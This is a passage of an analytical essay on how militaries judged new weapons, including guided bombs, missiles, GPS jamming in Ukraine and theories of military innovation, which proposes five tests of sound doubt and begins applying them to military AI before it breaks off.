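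The example assumes that each bomb's error is independent of the others, that every hit within 10 metres destroys the bunker, and that the crew has aimed at the right place. The formula also assumes that bombs scatter evenly in all directions around the aiming point, which doesn't describe guided bombs very well. Most land close to the target, but one whose guidance fails may land a kilometre away. If a fifth of the accurate bombs failed like that, each would have a 75 percent chance of hitting, and the planner would need two.

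### The first guided bombs

Before the Second World War, American airmen boasted that their Norden bombsight could put a bomb in a pickle barrel from 20,000 feet. The official survey of the bombing found that only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets in Europe fell within 1,000 feet. The formula gives a CEP of about 540 metres for that result, and at that accuracy the bunker would have required more than 9,500 bombs. Cloud, smoke and anti-aircraft fire contributed as much to the misses as the bombsight did.

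Germany tried steering bombs after release. A crewman watched a flare in the tail of the Fritz X, a heavy armour-piercing bomb, and corrected its fall by radio with a joystick. On 9 September 1943 two of these bombs sank the Italian battleship *Roma* and killed more than 1,200 men. But the bomber had to fly slowly and steadily while the crewman steered, which made it easy for fighters to catch. The Allies also soon built transmitters to jam the radio link. By the Normandy landings of June 1944 the guided bombs were achieving little.

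The American Azon bomb had more limited guidance. Its operator could steer it left or right but could not adjust how far it travelled, so it suited long, narrow targets. In Burma, one squadron used it to destroy more than two dozen bridges.

By 1945, guided bombs had shown that they could do certain jobs in good weather. The US Air Force then lost much interest in them because it was preparing for nuclear war. A nuclear bomb that destroys everything within two kilometres hardly needs guidance, even with a CEP of 540 metres. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Gradualism on Trial*, an Air Force history, attributes the service's reliance on some Navy fighters and munitions in Vietnam partly to this focus on nuclear weapons.

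### Missiles that missed

Designers had expected missiles to replace guns in air combat, and the early F-4 Phantom fighters carried no built-in gun. Between 1965 and 1968, about one in twelve of the radar-guided Sparrow missiles that American crews fired over Vietnam shot down an aircraft, as did about one in six of the heat-seeking Sidewinders. Peacetime tests had suggested that well over half would hit. A Phantom usually carried four Sparrows, and at a one-in-twelve success rate, firing all of them gave it less than a one-in-three chance of a kill.

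Engineers had designed the Sparrow mainly to hit bombers, which fly fairly straight. Over Vietnam, crews fired it at small fighters in tight turns. They usually had to identify an aircraft by eye before firing, so they lost the advantage of the missile's long range. Damp and rough handling damaged the electronics, and few pilots had practised firing under realistic conditions.

The Navy reviewed these failures in 1968 and in 1969 opened the school later known as Topgun. Navy pilots did several times better against North Vietnamese fighters in 1972 than they had before, while the Air Force, which had relied more on improving its equipment, made little progress. The early hit rates were therefore good evidence against the missiles as crews were then using them, but weaker evidence against the technology. In the Gulf War, later models of the Sparrow shot down an aircraft about a third of the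 time they were fired.

### The Thanh Hoa bridge

The bridge at Thanh Hoa carried a main North Vietnamese supply route across a river about 70 miles south of Hanoi. On 3 April 1965, according to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Attempts To Destroy The Thanh Hoa Bridge*, 79 American aircraft attacked it and failed to destroy it. Some fired the Bullpup, a guided missile the pilot steered with a joystick. Its 250-pound warhead did little more than scorch the structure.

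Don Hollway quotes John Vogt, one of the Air Force planners, who put the CEP of unguided bombs in combat at 250 to 350 feet. At that accuracy, it takes roughly 190 to 380 bombs to be 90 percent sure of landing one within 10 metres of a chosen point. Vogt thought destroying such bridges with unguided bombs would take more flights than every air force in the region could provide.

Accuracy alone wasn't enough either. In March 1967 Navy aircraft attacked the bridge with the Walleye, a glide bomb with a television camera in its nose. Three of the bombs hit within a few feet of one another, but their warheads were too small to bring the bridge down. Skeptics could now cite the attack as evidence that precision made no difference.

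By the count of LeMay Center's *September LeMay Doctrine Paragon* (2024), the United States flew 873 sorties (one flight by one aircraft) against the bridge and lost at least 11 aircraft without destroying it. Then came the Paveway, a kit that turned an ordinary bomb into a laser-guided one. It worked in three steps:

1. A crewman in an aircraft kept a laser beam on the target, which reflected some of the light.
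2. A sensor in the bomb's nose, divided into four quarters, compared how much of that light reached each quarter.
3. If one quarter received more than the others, fins turned the bomb in that direction until the light was even again.

In the spring of 1972, Phantoms dropped nine 3,000-pound laser-guided bombs on the bridge. The bombs hit the same place repeatedly and broke the western end off its support. Air Force Historical Foundation's *27 Apr 1972* dates the strike to 27 April and counts twelve aircraft, eight of them carrying laser-guided bombs. Many other accounts say cloud kept the crews from using their lasers that day and that the bridge fell on 13 May. On either date, about a dozen aircraft brought down a bridge that had survived 873 sorties. Guidance explains most of the difference, but the bombs were also four times as heavy as the 750-pound ones dropped in 1965.

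From this point, general doubt about guided bombs was no longer reasonable, though more specific doubts were still sound. A laser can't mark a target through cloud, and the Air Force history lists darkness and foul weather as the main exceptions to the new precision. North Vietnam has bad weather for much of the year.

Coonts and Tillman write in *First Laser Bombs Bust the Dragon's Jaw* that these bombs changed aerial warfare forever. If so, the change took a long time to reach most bombers.

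### Reformers, Assault Breaker and Ogarkov

Many Americans came out of the Vietnam War suspicious of complicated weapons. In the late 1970s a loose group of officers, analysts and politicians, who called themselves military reformers, argued that the Pentagon was buying weapons that were too complex. The group's best-known members included John Boyd, a retired fighter pilot, and the analyst Pierre Sprey. James Fallows spread their ideas in his 1981 book *National Defense*.

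The reformers objected that expensive weapons leave a force with too few of them and that complicated ones spend too much time under repair. They also said the services tested new weapons under easy conditions, against targets that did not fight back. The missile results from Vietnam especially supported the complaint about testing, and in 1983 Congress created an independent office to oversee testing under realistic combat conditions. Some reformers went further and predicted that sensors and guided weapons would fail in a major war, as the early missiles had over Vietnam.

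The Pentagon was meanwhile working on a much more ambitious use of guidance. If the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe, NATO expected it to attack in waves, or echelons, with fresh tank divisions following the first. Assault Breaker, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran from 1978 to 1982, aimed to destroy the later waves before they reached the front:

1. An aircraft well behind the front would detect moving columns of tanks by radar.
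2. A ground station would combine the radar reports and choose targets.
3. A missile would fly towards a column, with corrections from the radar on the way.
4. Over the column, the missile would release many small bombs, each of which would find a tank by itself.

In a 1982 test in New Mexico, five of the small bombs hit five tanks. The tanks were stationary, and nobody was jamming the radar or hiding from it, so the reformers could fairly call the test easy. The United States never fielded Assault Breaker as a complete system, but parts of it went into later systems, including the JSTARS radar aircraft and a long-range army missile, both used in combat in 1991.

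Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, took the idea more seriously than many Americans did. In May 1984 he told the Soviet army's newspaper that automated systems linking reconnaissance to long-range, accurate weapons could make conventional arms at least ten times as destructive, which would bring their effects close to those of weapons of mass destruction. Daniels explains that Soviet theorists found this so threatening because their plans for a war against NATO depended on larger numbers of troops and successive waves of attack, and the new weapons undercut both.

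The Soviet alarm is useful evidence because Soviet officers had no reason to flatter American engineers. But Ogarkov also wanted his government to spend more on electronics and new weapons, and an alarming account of American progress helped his case. The reformers were judging devices they had seen fail, while Ogarkov was considering what a complete system would do if it worked. Neither could cite a war in which anyone had tried such a system.

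### The Gulf War and its auditors

During the 1991 Gulf War, television viewers saw bombs fly through doors and down air shafts, and afterward the Pentagon and the manufacturers reported astonishing accuracy. The footage was real but unrepresentative. The General Accounting Office, which audited government spending for Congress, found in *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) that 92 percent of the munitions were unguided. The guided 8 percent accounted for about 84 percent of the total munitions cost.

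| What officials or manufacturers said | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| 80 percent of the bombs that F-117 stealth aircraft dropped hit their targets | A planned F-117 strike had a 41 to 60 percent chance of hitting |
| The newest laser-guided bomb needed one bomb per target | In a sample of 20 targets, crews dropped four on average and never fewer than two |
| 98 percent of Tomahawk cruise missiles succeeded | The figure covered launches, not hits |
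| Some aircraft could find and destroy targets in any weather | Cloud, smoke, dust and humidity often defeated their sensors |

The manufacturers had seriously exaggerated their weapons' accuracy, by a factor of about two. If 80 percent of strikes hit, two strikes are enough for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, but at GAO's rates it takes three to five. Vogt's estimate for unguided bombs in 1965 implied 190 or more for a small target. The improvement since 1965 was thus many times larger than the exaggeration, though a reader who learned only that the advertising was false could easily have missed it.

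Cost is a better argument for the sceptics. An unguided bomb cost $649 on average and a laser-guided one more than $30,000, so four guided bombs cost about as much as 185 unguided ones. Destroying the bunker in the earlier example would take:

- 333 unguided bombs at a CEP of 100 metres, for about $216,000;
- 84 unguided bombs at a CEP of 50 metres, for about $55,000;
- four guided bombs, for about $120,000.

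Whether guided bombs save money depends on how accurate the alternative is. In the few bridge attacks that analysts could compare, crews needed far fewer guided bombs than unguided ones, but the guided bombs cost more in total. Those totals exclude fuel, aircraft and the danger to crews, and dropping 84 bombs may take a dozen or more flights over enemy guns.

In 1996 GAO advised the Pentagon to reconsider how heavily it planned to rely on guided munitions. *GAO Launches a Dud*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, whose publisher campaigns for air power, found it "difficult to imagine worse military advice". The magazine had a point about GAO's comparison of cheap and expensive weapons. GAO found no consistent link between price and success, but that doesn't show that cheap bombs would have done as well against the bunkers, aircraft shelters and other hard targets for which pilots saved guided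 bombs. Intelligence analysts had also assessed damage at only 357 of the 862 strategic targets in the study, and several types of aircraft had often attacked a target before anyone checked it.

The auditors were more convincing when they argued that conditions had favoured the coalition. It had nearly six months to prepare, the terrain and climate mostly suited air attack, and Iraq used few electronic countermeasures, if any. GAO also credited tankers, unguided bombs and older aircraft such as the A-10, a relatively cheap attack plane that Sprey had helped to design. The reformers had been too pessimistic about guided weapons, but they were right that simple aircraft would still be valuable and that peacetime claims needed checking.

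An accurate bomb is useless if nobody knows where the target is. American planners had identified fewer than 15 percent of Iraq's nuclear-related facilities before the bombing ended, and the hunt for mobile Scud missile launchers produced no confirmed kills. Intelligence had become a limiting factor, which is one reason armed forces are now interested in AI-assisted targeting.

### Whether technology decided the war

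The coalition's ground attack lasted only 100 hours, and very few coalition troops died. A common explanation was that guided weapons had already destroyed the Iraqi army or broken its will. GAO's figures cast doubt on the claim that the army had been destroyed, since more than 70 percent of the tanks in three Republican Guard divisions, among Iraq's best units, were still intact when the ground attack began.

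Stephen Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) rejects both this explanation and its main rival, that the Iraqis were weak. Almost everybody had expected the coalition to win, so Biddle set out to explain its losses instead. By his figures, fewer than one in every 3,000 coalition soldiers was killed, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its very successful war of 1967. Better technology or weak opponents might explain an easy win, but Biddle did not think either could explain losses that low.

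He answered that technology and skill had interacted. At the Battle of 73 Easting, on 26 February 1991, American tanks came out of a sandstorm and quickly destroyed a Republican Guard force. Thermal sights let the American crews see through the blowing sand. The Iraqis had also made basic mistakes, including poor fighting positions and a lack of outposts to warn them. In computer simulations, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis corrected their mistakes, and also rose if the Americans lacked their advanced equipment.

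Some invented numbers show what an interaction means. Suppose an attacker would normally lose 1,000 lives. Better technology alone would reduce that to 700, and so would a clumsy enemy alone. If the two effects were independent, together they would reduce it to 490. Biddle claims the losses would be far lower, perhaps 50 in this example, because accurate weapons make an enemy's mistakes more deadly. A well-trained enemy who uses cover properly gives those weapons much less to hit.

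If Biddle is right, a country that pays for new weapons by cutting its own training may be giving up what makes them effective. He defended the argument a year later in the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). His argument is stronger on close combat than on the war as a whole. A simulation depends on the rules its designers choose, and one battle may not be typical. Tens of thousands of Iraqis surrendered after weeks of bombing, which supports the view that air attack had broken their will, although many of them were also badly trained conscripts. Biddle's argument also doesn't settle the narrower question of whether guidance had changed bombing, because fixed targets such as bridges can't take cover as skilled troops can.

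### When guided bombs became normal

Later wars settled that narrower question.

| Air campaign | Approximate guided share | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 8% | Laser-guided bombs mainly for difficult targets |
| Bosnia, 1995 | 69% | Only about 1,000 bombs in all |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 30–35% | First combat use of the satellite-guided JDAM |
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | 60% | JDAMs in large numbers |
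| Iraq, 2003 | 68% | Nearly 20,000 guided munitions |

The shares are approximate because official counts differ in which weapons they include. The shares did not rise steadily, because Bosnia was a small campaign in which NATO was especially anxious to avoid killing civilians.

The JDAM made the greatest difference. It is a tail kit that steers an ordinary bomb to a set of coordinates using GPS and onboard motion sensors. Each kit cost about $20,000. Nobody had to see the target or keep a laser on it, so the bomb worked through cloud, removing the weather problem that had limited laser guidance since 1972.

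Guided bombs also changed how air forces planned. In the Second World War, planners worked out how many aircraft each target needed, and hundreds might fly against one factory. Guided bombs let them plan for one aircraft to hit several targets. A B-2 bomber could carry 16 large JDAMs and aim each at a different building. This accuracy still depended on planners choosing the right target. In May 1999 a B-2 hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five JDAMs because American intelligence had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military office.

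By the 2000s the United States had much of what Ogarkov had feared, but it helped less in the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan than enthusiasts had hoped. Wirtz notes that rising costs, the spread of the technology and enemies driven by religion or ideology all reduced its value. One of his students remarked that precision strikes do not work "when the opponent's ideology is the target".

### Jamming in Ukraine

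GAO's 1997 audit reported that some experts worried an enemy might jam GPS guidance. The Navy was adding GPS to the Tomahawk because the missile navigated partly by comparing the ground below with a stored map, which worked poorly over flat desert. For the next quarter century, the United States mostly fought enemies who could not jam GPS on a large scale.

Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS* describes two methods that Russian forces have used to disrupt GPS across Ukraine since 2022. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal with radio noise, and spoofing sends a false signal that makes the receiver calculate the wrong position.

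In May 2024, the Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments of GPS-guided Excalibur shells. In early 2023, more than half of Ukraine's Excalibur shells hit their targets. Within months the rate was below 10 percent, and Ukraine stopped using them. At 50 percent, a gun crew needs four shells for a 90 percent chance of a hit, but at 10 percent it needs 22. In *Too Critical to Fail*, his testimony to Congress, Patt (2024) cited the military analyst Jack Watling for a steeper fall, from 70 percent to 6 percent in six weeks. According to the Ukrainian assessments, crews had fired fewer shells late in the period and had not seen where many of them landed, so the exact rate is uncertain, though there is little doubt that it collapsed.

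The JDAM's record was more mixed. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* recounts that a Ukrainian air force spokesperson praised the bomb's accuracy in March 2023, and that leaked American documents showed concern about jamming a month later. According to Ukrainian assessments, jammed bombs missed by between 65 feet and three-quarters of a mile. The manufacturer supplied better equipment in May, but Russia stepped up its jamming, and the hit rate reached a low in July. The hit rate was still above 60 percent for much of the year.

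Even a small loss of accuracy matters. If jamming raises a bomb's CEP from 5 metres to 20, the bunker in the earlier example takes 14 bombs instead of one. In January 2024 Ukraine's military command asked its allies for unguided cluster rockets, partly because jamming could not affect them.

Other guided weapons did much better. Nearly 90 percent of the GBU-39s, small American glide bombs that Ukraine received in November 2023, hit their targets. Britain's Storm Shadow missile also did better because it can navigate by terrain as well as by satellite. A Ukrainian gunner would have been right to give up on Excalibur in 2023, but its failure did not mean that precision weapons in general were obsolete. One Ukrainian official expected the weapons that still worked to become less effective within a year too.

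The alternatives to GPS guidance have their own limits. The Belfer Center paper finds that cameras fail under cloud and terrain matching works badly over flat ground, much the same problems that GPS was supposed to solve. It recommends combining several methods so that one can take over when another fails. Vivdych (2026), in *Jamming doesn't stop Russia hitting bridges*, reports a Ukrainian expert's view that Russia's Iskander missiles still hit bridges because they scan the target by radar in the last seconds of flight.

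Russia has also improved the satellite guidance of its own glide bombs. It fits them with antennas with several elements, which can reduce reception from a jammer's direction while still picking up the satellites. More elements can block more jammers. According to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026), the bombs' antennas had four elements before March 2024, when eight-element versions appeared, and twelve-element versions followed by April 2025.

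The best public evidence of the effect is *У 2026 році російські КАБи суттєво збільшили точність ударів* (Drozdova, 2026), a study for the Ukrainian site Texty that counted bomb craters in satellite images. Russian crews were mostly bombing the tree lines where Ukrainian soldiers dig in, so craters in open fields were probably misses. In an area near Selydove in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters lay outside the fields. Random bombing would have put about 218 there, so bombs landed outside the fields only 1.3 times as often as they would have by chance. In a heavily bombed area near Huliaipole between May and July 2026, they did so about 2 to 3.5 times as often.

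The ratios are only a rough guide to accuracy, because the researchers did not know the real aiming points and the two areas differ in other ways. Accuracy matters to the people in a dugout because a direct hit destroys it, while a bomb that lands 30 to 40 metres away usually leaves it standing. The ratio fell slightly between May and July, and the researchers think Ukrainian jammers may have been adapting to the new antennas.

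## What separated sound doubt from costly complacency

Ukraine gave up on Excalibur shells in 2023 because their hit rate had collapsed. American admirals expected little of carriers in 1925 because carrier planes couldn't lift a bomb heavy enough to sink a battleship. Both doubts were sound at the time. Such a doubt becomes harmful when the facts change and the doubters don't find out. So whether past sceptics had any way of noticing such changes matters more than whether they were right at the start.

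### Five tests

The four cases suggest five questions to ask about a doubt:

1. Did the doubters name a limiting factor that somebody could measure? If they say a gun is too heavy to carry into an attack, people can tell when that stops being true. If they say it is overrated, there is nothing to check.
2. Did they keep measuring that factor, and was it changing?
3. Did they run trials that could have proved them wrong, and keep a small force that used the weapon?
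4. Did they judge the weapon together with the organisation it needed, or only the device?
5. Did they take account of other countries' wars?

The force in the third question can be very small. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation* describes the *Langley* as a converted coal ship that was no great advance on British designs and that the US Navy intended to be "no more than an experiment". Joseph Reeves was still able to learn from it what a better deck routine could do.

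A force that answers yes to every question can still be wrong about a weapon, but it is more likely to discover the mistake before the fighting starts. The table applies the questions to eight groups, each of which had to judge one of the four weapons.

| Who judged what | 1. Measurable limit | 2. Kept measuring | 3. Fair trials, small force | 4. Judged with organisation | 5. Foreign wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
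| British Army, machine gun | Yes: weight, jams | No: a 1901 committee ignored the gun | Partly: kept two per battalion, refused six | No: split guns among battalions | Partly: many reports, little change |
| German Army, machine gun | Unclear: adopted it late | Unclear | Yes: tested ideas from the ranks | Yes: companies of six | Yes: saw how guns helped defenders |
| US Army, machine gun | Yes: weight, finding the range | No: chose a new gun after a brief trial | No: almost no practice ammunition | No: no branch responsible | No: observers reported on their own branches |
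| US Navy, carrier | Yes: light bombs, few planes aloft | Yes: war games, yearly exercises | Yes: *Langley* from 1922 | Mostly: new deck routine, no carrier groups | Yes: British flying in 1914–18 |
| Royal Navy, carrier | Yes: few planes, little warning | No: slow landings hid the potential | Partly: several carriers, none at full strength | No: RAF controlled the aircraft | Little to learn from before 1939 |
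| US Navy, radar to 1934 | Yes: no precise position | Partly: nobody full time at first | Partly: laboratory work, no sea trial | No: treated radio as communications | No war had used radar |
| British Air Ministry, radar from 1935 | Yes: distance, then height | Yes: repeated trials | Yes: Daventry, Biggin Hill | Yes: filter room, telephones | No war had used radar |
| American reformers, guided weapons | Yes: hit rates, cost, repairs | Partly: relied on early missile results | Yes: wanted realistic tests | No: judged devices, not the network | Little: relied on Vietnam |

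The first test hardly separates good judgement from bad, because almost every doubter could name a real fault. A specific objection is better than a vague one, but it shouldn't reassure the doubter who holds it.

The fourth test works best. The only groups that mostly or fully passed it were the German Army, the US Navy's carrier force and the British Air Ministry, which also made the best early use of their weapons. A crew notices at once when a gun jams, but nobody at a trial notices that a filter room or a machine-gun company is missing, because nobody has thought of it yet.

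Foreign wars were of limited help, since half the groups had little or nothing to learn from. Van Tol finds that the Royal Navy's experience in the First World War persuaded many senior American admirals to support aviation. But the Americans knew so little about the carriers of Japan, their likely enemy, that their war games usually gave Japanese aircraft the same qualities as American ones.

The Royal Navy's poor score is open to dispute. Kuo argues in *Military Innovation and Technological Determinism* (2020) that Britain used carriers differently because it had bases in the regions where it expected to fight and faced enemy aircraft flying from land. On this view, British carrier warfare was a creative response to geography and worked well for the first couple of years of the Second World War. Naval Gazing (2024) adds that bombers had become so fast that fighters could not take off in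 time once lookouts saw them. Guns and armour therefore looked like the best protection, even though armour left room for fewer planes.

That was a sound and measurable objection to relying on fighters. But Britain was developing the radar that would remove it, and by 1945 British carriers were operating the way American ones did. Kuo's argument is a good excuse for the ships Britain designed, but a weaker one for how long the navy took to learn what carriers could do with more planes and a faster deck routine.

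### Two promises that failed

If the tests are valid, they should also support doubters who turned out to be right. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) gives two American examples.

A rail gun uses electric current instead of explosives to drive a shell along two metal rails, potentially fast enough to travel more than 200 nautical miles. One official at the US Navy's research office called it a "revolutionary leap". The navy spent about $500 million on it over fifteen years and cancelled it in 2021. Heat wore out the barrel quickly, the gun fired slowly because each shot needed so much power, and ships had little electricity to spare.

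Doubts about the rail gun do well on the first four tests. Each fault was measurable, engineers had years of trials in which to fix it, and the ship's power supply was part of the system the gun needed. Because the early trials went well, no one could have used the tests at the outset to predict that the faults would persist. Applying them would have led to roughly what the navy did, which was to spend about $33 million a year finding out and to stop when the faults remained.

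The tests work less well on missile defence. In 1961 Richard Morse, the US Army's director of research and development, told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors meant to stop Soviet missiles. Five years later the secretary of the army said that engineers had solved all the major problems of its successor, Nike-X. The programme eventually became Safeguard, whose single site opened in North Dakota in 1975. The United States shut it within months because it cost too much and might not stop a large attack.

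The first two tests work only if the doubter measures the right thing. Safeguard had 100 interceptors, the most that the US treaty with the Soviet Union allowed. Even if every one had hit, the 101st warhead would have got through. A doubter who tracked engineering faults would have seen them disappear one by one and might have concluded that the system was ready, but counting Soviet warheads would have shown that the problem was getting worse.

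No test shows how the enemy will respond or whether the force has prepared for the right war. Trials of the Pentomic Army might have revealed its inadequate radios, but not its planners' mistake about which war to expect.

Lin attributes such optimism partly to the American military's "can-do" culture, rivalry between services, and managers who understate problems to win funding. Lin recommends independent reviews and phased funding for new weapons. Phased funding helps enforce the third test, because a bad result then stops further payment.

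### Why some forces checked their doubts

Several scholars have tried to explain why some armed forces adopt new methods and others don't. Each explanation fits some of these cases but fits at least one badly.

Barry Posen argues in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces seldom change much by themselves in peacetime, and that civilian leaders make them change when danger grows, often with help from a dissenting officer. British air defence fits this account fairly well, because a committee of civilian scientists did much of the work while Germany rearmed, although Dowding needed little pushing. British carriers fit it badly, because civilian leaders created the RAF in 1918 and so deprived the navy of the officers who knew most about aircraft.

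Civilians did help American carrier aviation. A law that van Tol dates to 1925 required the commanders of carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations to be aviators. Moffett also cultivated members of Congress, whereas British naval officers had to take their case to an often hostile Air Ministry. Civilian intervention seems to have helped when it protected people who were already experimenting and done harm when it moved them elsewhere.

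Stephen Rosen gives civilians less credit in *Winning the Next War*. He argues that respected senior officers bring about peacetime innovation by creating a career path that lets younger officers who believe in the new method rise. The change therefore takes about as long as a junior officer takes to become a senior one. The 1925 law created such a path for American naval aviators, and the Royal Navy had no equivalent.

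Radar fits Rosen's account badly, because Britain built its system in about five years, too quickly for a new generation of officers to reach the top. Japan also fits it badly. The Japanese navy put all its large carriers under one command before the Americans did, even though its personnel rules limited the number of aviators. Those limits eventually hurt its carrier force.

Michael Horowitz focuses on a military's capacity to adopt an innovation. Part of that capacity is organisational, which the summary accompanying the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* defines as the ability to change recruiting, training or operations. The theory implies that expensive and disruptive innovations will spread slowly, as aircraft carriers did. It fits the machine gun badly, because Britain could apparently have afforded more guns before 1914 and could have grouped them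 into companies, but its General Staff saw little need.

An organisation's capacity to change is also hard to measure before it has changed or failed to. When Horowitz studied which terrorist groups adopted suicide bombing, he used a group's age as a proxy for its flexibility. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF thought size would be a better measure. If the two measures give different results, a scholar who already knows which groups adopted suicide bombing can choose the one that fits the outcome.

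I. B. Holley, a historian and Air Force reserve general, came to the subject in 1943 as a sergeant teaching aerial gunnery, when researchers showed that what the instructors taught was wrong. His essay collection *Technology and Military Doctrine* (Holley, 2004) quotes the naval writer Alfred Thayer Mahan, who observed that one or two energetic people can improve a weapon, while new tactics have to overcome "the inertia of a conservative class". But Holley puts more of the blame on missing procedures. In 1978 he found that many American organisations were responsible for doctrine but had very little guidance on how to collect and analyse experience.

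If Holley is right, a force with good procedures for learning should exploit a weapon sooner, even if its generals are conservative. The German army of 1914 fits this well, but British radar is a weaker fit. The RAF worked out at Biggin Hill how to use radar before it had any, whereas Holley expects doctrine to come mostly from experience and to lag behind new devices.

Sometimes one officer acts as a *gatekeeper*, controlling which ideas and evidence reach the people who decide. James Ripley, who ran the Union Army's ordnance department in the American Civil War, delayed buying breech-loading and repeating rifles, although an ordinary marksman with a Spencer repeater could fire seven shots in 12 seconds. Lesley McNair preferred anti-tank guns to a heavier American tank. In exercises he ran in 1941, those guns accounted for 91 percent of the tanks "destroyed", but the rules favoured the guns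 so strongly that the exercises could hardly have proved him wrong.

Gatekeeping explains delay best when one office controls a whole field. It doesn't explain the dispute over guided weapons, in which the best-known doubters were outsiders and the services kept buying the weapons. According to a review by FitzSimonds (2002), William McBride's *Technological Change and the United States Navy, 1865–1945* extends a similar argument to a navy's entire leadership. McBride holds that senior officers generally resist any technology that threatens the current capital ship and would transfer power to people with other skills. Many battleship admirals did behave that way, but the same navy gave its airmen their own bureau, and Reeves himself came from battleship gunnery.

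### When innovation makes a force worse

Most of this scholarship tries to explain why forces fail to innovate. Kuo, who blames harmful innovation on a gap between duties and resources, thinks the danger greatest when duties grow while money and manpower shrink. He expects this "wicked mismatch" to do its damage in steps:

1. Officers fear that the force can't do its job, so they listen to radical proposals that promise more for less.
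2. They want the proposal to work, so they interpret weak evidence generously.
3. They hurry, and give up old capabilities too soon.
4. In war the new capability proves insufficient alone, and the old skills have decayed.

If a force's duties grow or its resources shrink, but not both, Kuo expects slower and more careful change. The force is under enough pressure to experiment but can still keep what already works.

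His main case is the British army between the world wars. It shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000 within about two years of the armistice, while the empire it had to police was larger than ever. Its budget then fell by another quarter in the mid-1920s. J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart claimed that a fast force almost entirely of tanks could win a European war, police the empire and cost less, and that one remodelled division would be worth at least four existing ones.

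The army tested the idea in 1927 and 1928 with the world's first fully mechanised brigade, which failed to meet its objectives in the exercises. Critics warned that tanks without infantry and artillery would be vulnerable to anti-tank guns, and that the tanks of the time kept breaking down. The army still built the idea into its doctrine and organisation.

In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, British forces began almost every battle with more infantry, tanks and artillery than their opponents. The open desert was also the terrain the reformers had wanted. Kuo therefore attributes much of the army's poor performance to its organisation. Erwin Rommel's generalship seems a weaker explanation, because he commanded for most of the period and British results still varied, improving in late 1942.

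Germany is a less convincing comparison. Kuo says that its army did not face a wicked mismatch. That is easier to accept for the years after 1933, when its money and numbers grew quickly, than for the 1920s, when the Treaty of Versailles limited it to 100,000 men and it had potential enemies to the east and west. Kuo treats Germany as an illustration, not a direct test of the theory. His dissertation, *Military Magic*, adds two comparisons, one of the US Navy and Air Force before the Korean War and one of the Army's Pentomic divisions and their replacements. These make the argument less dependent on Britain, though three comparisons are still few.

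The British tank reformers appear to pass the third test, since they ran trials and had a small experimental force. But no result would have changed their minds, because they could always say that a prototype did not show what the finished force would do. Enthusiasts therefore need to answer the same questions as doubters, including what would convince them that they were wrong.

Kuo also defends the officers who resist change, whom he prefers to call "maintainers". Their objections force innovators to show that a new method is better and not merely new. Moffett and Reeves had to convince a navy full of battleship officers, which probably improved their methods. Such resistance is useful only if evidence can eventually overcome it.

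### What people could have known at the time

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was after learning what happened. It can affect the five tests in two ways, because knowing the outcomes shaped the questions and also influences how anyone scores the answers.

The fourth test matches the outcomes in all eight rows of the table, which looks impressive. Suppose a historian tried 50 yes-or-no questions that had nothing to do with success, so that every answer was a coin toss:

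- The chance that one question matches all eight outcomes is 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256.
- The chance that at least one of the 50 does is 1 − (255/256)⁵⁰, or about 18 percent.
- The chance that at least one matches seven or more is about 83 percent.

The test of organisation probably does better than chance, because the cases show why organisation mattered. Radar, for example, did little good until someone could pass what it detected to the fighters. But eight cases are too few to establish how reliable the test is, and some share a country or a war, so they aren't fully independent.

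Later accounts can also make success look inevitable. Military Strategy Magazine describes how early histories of the American fast carriers stressed shipbuilding and better aircraft, while later ones showed how uncertain the fighting of 1942 had been. In October 1942, with the *Hornet* sunk and the *Enterprise* damaged, an admiral had good reason to be less confident about carriers than people later became.

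Officers could have applied the first and third tests at the time, and some did. The Joint Board identified the bomb problem in 1921, and Dowding insisted on a trial before he paid for radar. But Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* points out that forces sometimes try new weapons in wars entirely unlike the ones the weapons were built for, so success there may prove little about how they would perform in the intended kind of war.

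People at the time could apply only half of the second test, because they could see that a limit had moved but not whether it would keep moving. Carrier aircraft and rail guns both improved in trials, but only the aircraft improved enough.

The fourth test is the hardest to apply in advance, because nobody can inspect an organisation that doesn't exist yet. But people can simulate one cheaply, as they did at Newport and Biggin Hill. The British army could have put six machine guns under one officer during an exercise for almost no money.

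Everyone could observe foreign wars, but people disagreed about what they meant, as they did after Manchuria. Readers seeking expert guidance could have turned to Jan Bloch, a Polish banker. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Brose, 2019) recounts his 1898 prediction that smokeless powder and better rifles would overturn the way armies fought. Bloch also thought the slaughter would make war impossible, and in 1900 nobody could have been sure which half of the prediction to believe.

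Doubters can protect themselves from hindsight by writing down in advance what would change their minds. Suppose an admiral had written in 1925, when the *Langley* had never flown more than six planes at once, that carriers would deserve another look once one ship could fly 20 at once. The *Langley* reached 22 in early 1927, fifteen years before Midway. Carrier bombs were still too light to sink a battleship, but the admiral would have known that the number of planes was no longer the main problem.

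## How military AI compares with the past cases

People who doubt military AI, like the admirals of 1925, have mostly named measurable faults, such as invented facts, jamming and the need for a pilot for every drone. These doubts pass the first of the five tests, but so did nearly all the doubts in the historical cases, including the ones that proved harmful. It matters more whether the faults are shrinking and whether the doubters are tracking them.

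### Which limits have moved

The table compares six common claims about what AI can't do in war with recent evidence. The drone entries come mainly from the Carnegie study by Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, and the planning entry comes from Air Force trials.

| What AI supposedly can't do | What has changed | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a drone when jamming cuts the radio link | A $300 module carries on to a target the pilot has already chosen | The strikes are not very precise |
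| Draw up workable plans | In September 2025, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable | People had prepared the data |
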